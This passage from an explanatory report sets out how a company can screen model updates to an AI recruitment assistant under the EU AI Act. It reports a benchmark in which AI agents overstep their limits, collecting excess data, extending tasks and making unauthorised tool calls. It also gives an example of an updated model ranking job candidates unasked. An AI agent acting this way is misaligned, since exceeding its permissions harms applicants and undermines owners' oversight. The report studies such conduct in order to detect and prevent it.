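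The researchers built 648 tasks in seven areas, including finance, security and office work. They designed each task with an authorised route that took some effort and a tempting shortcut that broke a limit on data, tools, the scope of the task or how long the agent should continue. They ran 13 models, with some also tested in two more elaborate agent designs, for a total of 25,207 runs. A fixed rule looked for forbidden calls, and another model judged whether the agent had completed the task. These are some of the results with the simplest design:

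| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs with an unauthorised call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.5% | 23.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% |

The models that completed more tasks generally made unauthorised calls more often, so an owner who chose between them by success rate alone could end up with more unauthorised access. But three models with nearly the same success rate made unauthorised calls at quite different rates, so success rate alone doesn't predict how often a model will make them.

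Collecting too much data was the most common problem, and it usually happened fairly early in a run. Agents tended to extend the task later on. For the three models that overstepped in more than half of their runs, a task that led to overstepping once did so in about 83% to 86% of repeated runs. A company that replays its tasks a few times would have a good chance of finding behaviour that regular.

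The percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test, and they kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of the two models in those trials, which may partly explain why it has the highest rate in the table. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without an unauthorised call, so most tasks didn't force the agent to overstep. But a person who checked 20 tasks found the authorised route feasible in only 70% of them. The study also didn't compare a model with its direct successor, so it doesn't show how often updates make overstepping more common.

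One of its results shows why fewer unauthorised calls don't by themselves make a new version better. A more elaborate design, which had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan its work before carrying it out, cut the share of runs with such calls from 61% to 8%. But among the runs without such calls, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%, which means that much of the apparent gain in safety came with unfinished tasks.

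#### Choosing badly with the right tool available

Agents also choose poor tools when no rule is involved. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 327 retail tasks and a library of 1,665 tools. The agent couldn't see the whole library, so it had to search for tools, call them and use the results to work out what it needed next. Even the shortest solution took at least five different tools.

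Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77% of tasks correct, and GPT-5.4 got 52%. The models predate GPT-6, so the scores are of little use for judging the best models now on sale. The analysis of the failures is more useful to an owner. In 78% of cases where an agent in a failed run made a call that brought it no closer to the answer, it had already found a suitable tool. Agents seem to favour the tools they found last. About three quarters of those unhelpful calls used a tool from a recent search, whereas the suitable tool was often one the agent had found earlier.

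An owner with hundreds of tools should keep the tool library and the search software fixed when comparing versions, because a different order of search results could look like a change in the model. This is a small problem for the recruitment company, which has only four tools, all of them always visible to the model.

More searching didn't guarantee better results either. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 58 turns, with about ten searches per tool call. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 20 turns, with fewer than two searches per tool call, and its success rate was 25 percentage points higher.

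Liu and colleagues then replaced some tools with broken ones. When only the longest route to the answer still worked, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11%. For the four models they examined in detail, the most harmful single type of fault was a tool that returned a wrong value without an error message. The recruitment company should include faults like this in its comparison, for example by making the file tool return an empty page for one application. If the old version reports the missing CV but the new one summarises the applicant from the covering letter alone, the update has removed an important check.

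### Should permissions define the risk instead?

A company could avoid most of this work by rating the assistant on what its tools allow it to do, regardless of how the model usually uses them. Narayanan and Nagaraj's tool score works this way, so the recruitment assistant still scores 6 even though the new version ranks candidates in more than twice as many tasks.

Rating permissions fits awkwardly with their own argument that an inventory should reflect what an agent is currently doing, but there are good reasons to do it. A supplier can change a model's habits overnight, while a limit in the company's code survives the update. Scoring an agent by its usual tool use also understates the risk of rare disasters. If the score multiplied each tool's weight by the share of tasks that use it, a trading tool with a weight of 5 that an agent used once in 100 tasks would add only 0.05. A tool with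 a weight of 0.5 that read internal data in every task would add ten times as much. The agents in Cao and colleagues' study could make forbidden calls only because those calls were available to them.

Permissions are often too coarse to rule out every unacceptable call, though. The recruitment assistant has to read applications, and the same tool that opens today's CV may open one from five years ago. Cao and colleagues' rule for detecting violations checked a call's inputs as well as the tool's name, because a tool can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. An owner can write some limits into code, such as restricting the file tool to the current vacancy, but it is much harder to write code that decides whether a web search about an applicant is necessary.

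The company also has to use permissions consistently when it rates risk. Judged by its permissions, the assistant is a system that ranks people. A lower rating would again depend on how the assistant usually behaves, which the company has to check after every update.

For each tool, the company can ask whether it would accept a new model version using that tool in every task, with any input the code allows. If so, a change in how the model uses the tool affects only cost and speed. The assistant's access to CVs for the current vacancy probably passes this test. The ranking tool doesn't, so the company should remove it or have its code run it only after a recruiter presses a button. OpenAI also recommends giving GPT-5.6 only the tools relevant to its task, but for reasons of performance and cost.

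With the button in place, an update could no longer cause the ranking tool to run without a recruiter's consent. The company should still count the ranking calls its code blocks, because a version that often makes them may also be including judgments of candidates in the summaries.

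## Screening an update step by step

The recruitment company has found that the new version is more accurate on average, much worse on foreign qualifications and far readier to rank candidates. It still has to decide whether to install the new version, and whether its classification and assurance file need work. A full screening takes eleven steps:

| Step | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|
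| 1. Establish that something changed | Narayanan and Nagaraj's version checks, plus a nightly test |
| 2. Hold the old version if possible | Suppliers' advice to pin versions |
| 3. Obtain the supplier's account | Suppliers' notices and the AI Act's documentation duties |
| 4. Check purpose, people affected, permissions and autonomy | The AI Act, and Narayanan and Nagaraj's risk score |
| 5. Run a paired replay | Research on negative flips, and Kaplan's null test |
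| 6. Compare the results with limits set beforehand | The compatibility gate of Chishti and colleagues |
| 7. Trace each finding to the claims it weakens | Engineering research on safety cases |
| 8. Decide on the classification | The AI Act and the European Commission's draft guidelines |
| 9. Choose an outcome | Synthesis |
| 10. Release in stages, with a way back | Suppliers' own practice, and research on monitoring safety claims |
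| 11. Record a new baseline | Narayanan and Nagaraj, and research on safety cases |

Each source covers only part of this procedure. The order of the steps, the nightly test and the four possible outcomes combine ideas from several sources, and nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on a series of real updates.

### Finding out what changed

Most screenings will start with a supplier's notice or a new version number, but suppliers can also change a model without notice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons why traditional safety arguments fit AI badly, since those arguments assume that a system doesn't change after it passes.

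To catch silent changes, the company can run 50 test applications every night. If a change makes the assistant fail on one application in 20, one night's tests have a 92% chance of including a failure. If it fails on one in 100, the chance is 39% for one night but 97% over a week, provided the company uses different applications each night. Chishti and colleagues also log the model's name and the time of every test. If the name stays the same, the company can separate results from before and after the change only by time.

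The company then pins the old version. If the change has already reached the pinned version, the company can no longer keep the old one, but it can still turn off ranking and drafting in its own code and leave summarising on. While the old version is available, the company should run it several times on every test and save the answers and tool logs.

In the third step, the company asks the supplier whether and when it changed the weights, serving software, filters or default settings. The company should read the supplier's terms first, because they can affect whether the supplier has to help. CERRE explains that under Article 25(2) of the AI Act, the original provider of a system does not have to help a company that turns the system into a high-risk one if the provider has clearly ruled out that change. Article 25(4), which covers suppliers of components, has no such exception, and CERRE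 finds it unclear whether a supplier that forbids high-risk uses must still cooperate under it.

The company can take the fourth step without running any tests. It asks:

- Will anyone use the assistant for a decision it didn't support before?
- Will it affect new groups of people, such as current employees?
- Can it use new tools or read new data?
- Will people check fewer of its actions?

Organisations tend to give a better model more work, so these answers often change with the version. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer's HR department starts using a system for screening outside applicants to decide internal promotions as well. It feeds the system performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that judges candidates from video recordings. In a less obvious variant, the department only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings. CERRE notes that this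 may shift the risk even though the code and training data are unchanged.

If any of the four answers is yes, the company should plan for a full reassessment, even if the test scores are good. For the recruitment assistant, all four answers are no. The company hasn't changed the assistant's tools or instructions, and recruiters use it for the same vacancies as before.

### Comparing the results with the limits

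The company replays the same tasks through both versions, running each version twice to measure random variation. To decide whether a result is within its limits, allowing for chance, it calculates the range of changes consistent with its results and compares the whole range with the limit. Medical researchers use a similar method to test whether a new drug is no worse than an old one.

Suppose the company allows a drop of at most two percentage points in complete summaries. In 1,000 paired tests, the new version loses 30 complete summaries and gains 20, a drop of one point. The 95% interval runs from a drop of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.4. That range extends past the limit, so the result is undecided and the company needs more tests. With 3,000 tests and the same rates, the interval would run from a drop of 1.8 points to a drop of 0.2. The new version would then pass, although it is probably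 slightly worse.

This method doesn't suit forbidden behaviour such as unrequested rankings, where a single case is a breach.

The limits also don't cover foreign qualifications. The company set a limit for differences between men and women but didn't consider applicants who trained abroad. It therefore needs a rule for differences it didn't anticipate: if a group of applicants does worse by more than chance would explain, the finding goes on to the next step as if it had breached a limit. The company can then set a limit for that group before the next update.

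### When the old version is gone

If a supplier changes a model silently or retires it, the company may have no old version to run, and its remaining options depend on what it saved.

| What the owner saved | What it can still compare | What it can no longer find out |
|---|---|---|
| Several sets of answers and tool logs | Individual cases, allowing for random variation | How the old version would handle new test cases |
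| One set of answers | Individual cases | How many differences are due to chance |
| Scores for each group | Each group's results | Which cases changed |
| Nothing | The new version with written requirements and human answers | Whether the update made things better or worse |

If a model grades the answers, the company should regrade the old answers along with the new ones, because the grading model may have changed too. The company should also keep a set of invented applications, since data protection rules may require it to delete real ones.

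An owner in the last row has to treat the new version as a new system. The recruitment company could ask recruiters to summarise 200 applications themselves and compare the assistant's summaries with theirs. This is slow, but a replay shows only whether the new version is as good as the old one, which may never have been good enough. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often judge an AI system by comparing it with an earlier system or with people whose work nobody ever formally certified.

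### Tracing findings to the assurance file

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long had to work out which parts of a safety case still hold after a change. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues describe its three parts as claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

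Tracing a change through such a file is laborious. *ACCESS* (2024) cites research finding that engineers mostly do it by hand, sometimes without a record of which parts depend on which.

Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose attaching to each piece of evidence a list of the inputs that produced it, with their version numbers. The evidence is out of date if the current version of any input is later than the one listed. Their example is a system that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. An engineer merges two parts of the software and updates the version number, and the check flags an earlier analysis that had shown the software couldn't get stuck in a loop. If the inputs had lists too, the check could also find evidence that depends on the change only indirectly. Jaradat and Graydon hadn't yet built or tested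 a tool to run this check.

For the recruitment company, the list for a test of summaries would include the model, the instructions, the tools and the set of test applications. A new model version would flag everything in the file except the hold on rejection emails. This shows the company what it can leave alone, but it doesn't separate claims that are now false from claims that only need a new test. It also misses silent updates, which don't change the version number. If a nightly test suggested a silent update, the company would have to mark the evidence as out of date manually.

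A method described in *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) sorts more finely. It marks each part of a safety case as "revise", "recheck" or "reuse", and follows dependencies through the file. However, it needs a model of the system before and after the change, plus a record of the differences, and only the supplier has those for the weights. The company can use the replay's findings in their place:

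- If a finding contradicts a claim, the company revises the claim or fixes the system.
- If nothing contradicts the claim but its evidence comes from the old version, the company rechecks it.
- If the claim doesn't depend on the model, the company reuses the evidence.

| Part of the file | Relevant finding | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries include every required qualification | Accuracy on foreign qualifications fell from 95% to 71% | Revise |
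| Summaries do not vary with apparent sex | The evidence comes from the old version | Recheck |
| The assistant does not rank candidates unasked | It did so in 45 of 500 tasks | Revise |
| No rejection email goes out without approval | The company's code is unchanged | Reuse |
| Recruiters read every application | A ranking on the screen may change their habits | Recheck |
| The assistant does only preparatory work and profiles nobody | Depends on the claim about ranking | Revise |

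The loss on foreign qualifications raises questions of fairness as well as accuracy. Where people trained is often related to their nationality or ethnic origin, so an assistant that overlooks foreign licences can put some ethnic groups at a disadvantage. The existing fairness claim covers only sex, but it may also be affected if more women than men among the hospital's applicants trained abroad. The company should retest that claim and add a new one about where applicants trained.

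A new claim needs its own evidence, even for the old version. Similarly, *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes software for automated driving that normally redoes only the part of an assurance case that a change affects. New requirements, however, make the existing case obsolete and call for new claims and evidence. The recruitment company already has the evidence it needs for the old version, because the replay measured that version's accuracy on foreign qualifications.

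A few incomplete summaries seemed acceptable because recruiters were said to read every application. That assumption is easy to overlook, but if recruiters start reading only the top five candidates' applications, the same error rate does more harm. No replay can test whether recruiters still read every application, so the company has to watch how they work.

### Whether the classification still holds

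The European Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not done so by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

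When the company reads its 500 tasks, it finds that recruiters had asked for a ranking in exactly the 30 tasks where the old version produced one. The old version therefore did nothing unexpected, but this undermines the exemption, because ranking on request was evidently part of the assistant's purpose, however the exemption document described it. Under the draft, the assistant was already high-risk before the update, which only revealed the mistake.

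Ranking people by suitability probably counts as profiling too. Under the European Commission's draft, profiling has to involve a prediction, an assessment or a judgement about someone, so sorting people by age or height doesn't necessarily qualify. A system that looks up an applicant's professional accreditation in an official register and reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" is exempt under the draft as a narrow procedural task, but a list of the best nurses goes well beyond such a task.

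#### If nobody intended the ranking

The law is less clear when the behaviour appears without anyone asking for it. Suppose a second company has a similar assistant with no ranking tool, and its recruiters have never asked it to compare people. After an update, 45 of 500 summaries contain remarks such as "strong fit for the role".

This company could argue that its classification hasn't changed. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation, and none of these has changed. The provider also has to make the assessment before putting the system into service, and it did so correctly. On this reading, the remarks are a defect in an exempt system, which the company should fix without reclassifying the system.

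Other parts of the draft support the opposite view. The European Commission expects the documents to describe what a system can do. If they present a system as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended under the draft, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's other material promotes such uses. Under the draft's rule on connected systems, it also matters whether their "configuration and functioning" influence a decision, and remarks about an applicant's fit could easily do so.

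The draft repeatedly relies on intention. It applies its rule on connected systems to AI agents only if their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. The Act denies the exemption to any system that "performs" profiling, which sounds like a test of behaviour, but the draft tells providers to ask what they intend the system to evaluate.

CERRE finds a similar gap in Article 25(1)(c), which makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk before. CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour and asks the Commission for guidance. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle who is responsible when an agent drifts into high-risk work. Each of the two recruitment companies is already clearly the provider of the assistant it built, but needs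 to know whether the exemption still applies.

The company's knowledge should count for a lot here. Until it ran the replay, the second company could honestly call the remarks unforeseen. If it has counted them in 9% of summaries and releases the new version anyway, it can hardly claim they are unintended, though one such remark in 10,000 summaries would still be a defect. Neither the Act nor the draft defines the line between these cases, so a careful owner should classify a system by any recurring behaviour it knows about and decides to keep.

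This rule may sometimes be stricter than the law requires, but a rule that is too lax is riskier because, under Article 80, authorities can review an exemption and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. CERRE concludes that much depends on how robust and well documented the provider's own assessment is. An exemption document that ignores the company's own test results would not look robust.

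### Choosing an outcome

| Outcome | Triggers | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and record | Every result is within its limit, all rechecked claims hold, and purpose, people, permissions and autonomy are unchanged | Installs the new version and files the results |
| Renew part of the assurance | Findings contradict some claims, or leave them undecided, but the classification is secure | Fixes or retests those parts before release |
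| Reassess fully | Purpose, people, permissions or autonomy changed, the classification is in doubt, or small changes have added up | Repeats the risk assessment and reviews the classification and the whole file |
| Reject or hold | The new version does something forbidden, or harms a group and the owner has no reliable remedy yet | Keeps the old version, or turns off the affected function |

An owner may need two of these outcomes at once, because holding an update determines which version runs now, while renewal and reassessment concern the file. If the old version has a serious security flaw or will soon be unavailable, the owner may have to release the new one early. The owner should then turn off the functions that failed, have people check the affected cases, and set an end date for the exception.

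The recruitment company should hold back the new version and reassess the assistant fully. The 45 unrequested rankings exceed the limit of zero, and the loss on foreign qualifications is too large for the version to be released without a remedy. The reassessment can't wait for the next version, because the exemption doesn't apply to the old version either.

The new version makes fewer mistakes overall, so the company should try to repair it rather than simply hold it back. It could add a list of foreign licences and their local equivalents to the assistant's instructions, then test the old and repaired versions on 800 new questions about foreign qualifications. Suppose the old version answers 760 correctly and the repaired one 752, with 28 questions lost and 20 gained. The drop is one percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.7. If the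 company had set a maximum drop of three points before the test, the repair would pass. The company would still have to repeat the other tests, because the longer instructions might make the model worse at other tasks.

### Testing the removal of the ranking tool

The company also has to address ranking. Running the tool only when a recruiter presses a button would stop unrequested calls, but recruiters would still use the assistant to rank people, so it would remain high-risk. Moving the tool into a separate product might not help either. Under the draft, a preparatory component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed outputs that materially influence the decision. If the separate product ranked candidates from the assistant's summaries, those summaries would materially influence the decision.

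The remaining option is to remove the tool. CERRE notes that, under the definition of substantial modification, a change can also take a system out of the high-risk category. But removing the tool changes the system, so the company has to check what the model does without it. It should test both versions of the model with and without the tool to separate the effect of the removal from that of the update. In this invented result, the company counts the tasks, out of 500, in which the assistant ranked or evaluated someone without being asked, whether through the tool or in its text.

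| | With the ranking tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2 | 2 |
| New version | 47 | 18 |

Removing the tool makes no difference to the old version, which had only two stray remarks. The company can take the tool away at once and correct the remarks separately. With the new version, removing the tool prevents most of the unrequested evaluations, but 18 remain. Sixteen more summaries than before now contain a judgement in the text itself. The company's code can't block these judgements as simply as it could a tool call, and a count of tool calls would miss them.

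The company should also look at the 30 tasks in which recruiters wanted a ranking. The assistant might explain that it can't rank people, write the ranking as a paragraph, or put the summaries in order of merit without saying so. Summaries may also get worse if the model previously read every application to rank them and now opens fewer files.

Recruiters may also find a way around the removal. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant, which some HR staff use to compare candidates systematically. CERRE finds such a company's legal position unclear. If recruiters start pasting summaries into a chatbot, it will still be ranking candidates, but nobody will be testing the ranking.

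If new instructions eliminate the remaining judgements in a fresh set of 500 tasks, the true rate could still be up to about 0.6%, so the company would need to keep checking samples. The exemption would also remain doubtful, because the assistant reads the job advert and selects the qualifications the advert requests. The draft accepts tools that present facts, such as an unaltered employment history, but counts assessing how well someone's experience matches the selection criteria as high-risk. "Holds a nursing licence" is a fact, but "meets four of the five requirements" is close to an assessment.

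The company could limit the assistant to extracting the same fields from every application, in the same order, and let recruiters compare applications with the advert. That would give it a reasonable case for the exemption. If it wants to keep summaries tailored to the vacancy, it should classify the assistant as high-risk and use the time until December 2027 to prepare. With that classification, it could bring back the ranking tool, but only with evidence that the rankings are accurate and fair.

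### Releasing the new version and recording it

Once a new version has passed, the company can run it alongside the old one before switching to it. Both versions summarise each new application, but recruiters see only the old version's summaries. This lets the company find problems in how the new version handles current applications before they affect anyone's chances.

Next, the company uses the new version for a few vacancies. It should switch whole vacancies rather than individual applicants, so that the same model summarises the applications of all nurses competing for a job.

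A limited release to real users may also have legal consequences. CERRE explains that Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions if they have a testing plan, register the test and obtain the participants' informed consent, among other safeguards. A provider that considers its system exempt doesn't have to follow this procedure, but it loses that defence if an authority rejects the exemption. The recruitment company would be safer completing its reassessment before the new version affects any applicants.

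During the release, the company needs signs that a claim is failing. Research on autonomous vehicles offers a model. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how the UL 4600 safety standard requires indicators that systematically pick up possible violations of safety claims. The recruitment company could track:

- how often recruiters add a missing qualification to a summary, by applicants' sex and where they trained
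- how many sampled summaries contain an evaluation
- how often recruiters open the full application

The company should decide in advance at which values it will return to the old version. To be able to return, it has to save the old instructions, settings and tool list together with the version name, and try the switch once before the release. It also has to finish the release before the supplier retires the old version. Going back doesn't undo decisions recruiters have already made, so the company needs a record of which version summarised each application. Recruiters can then reread the applications that a fault may have affected.

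After the last stage, the company records the new baseline, which includes the model's name, the test dates, the settings, instructions and tools, several sets of answers with their tool logs, and the limits that applied. It lists the inputs for each piece of evidence so that the next trace takes minutes instead of days. It also records why it accepted the new version and which findings it decided to tolerate. If an exemption is still claimed for the assistant, the document that explains it has to describe what the new version does.
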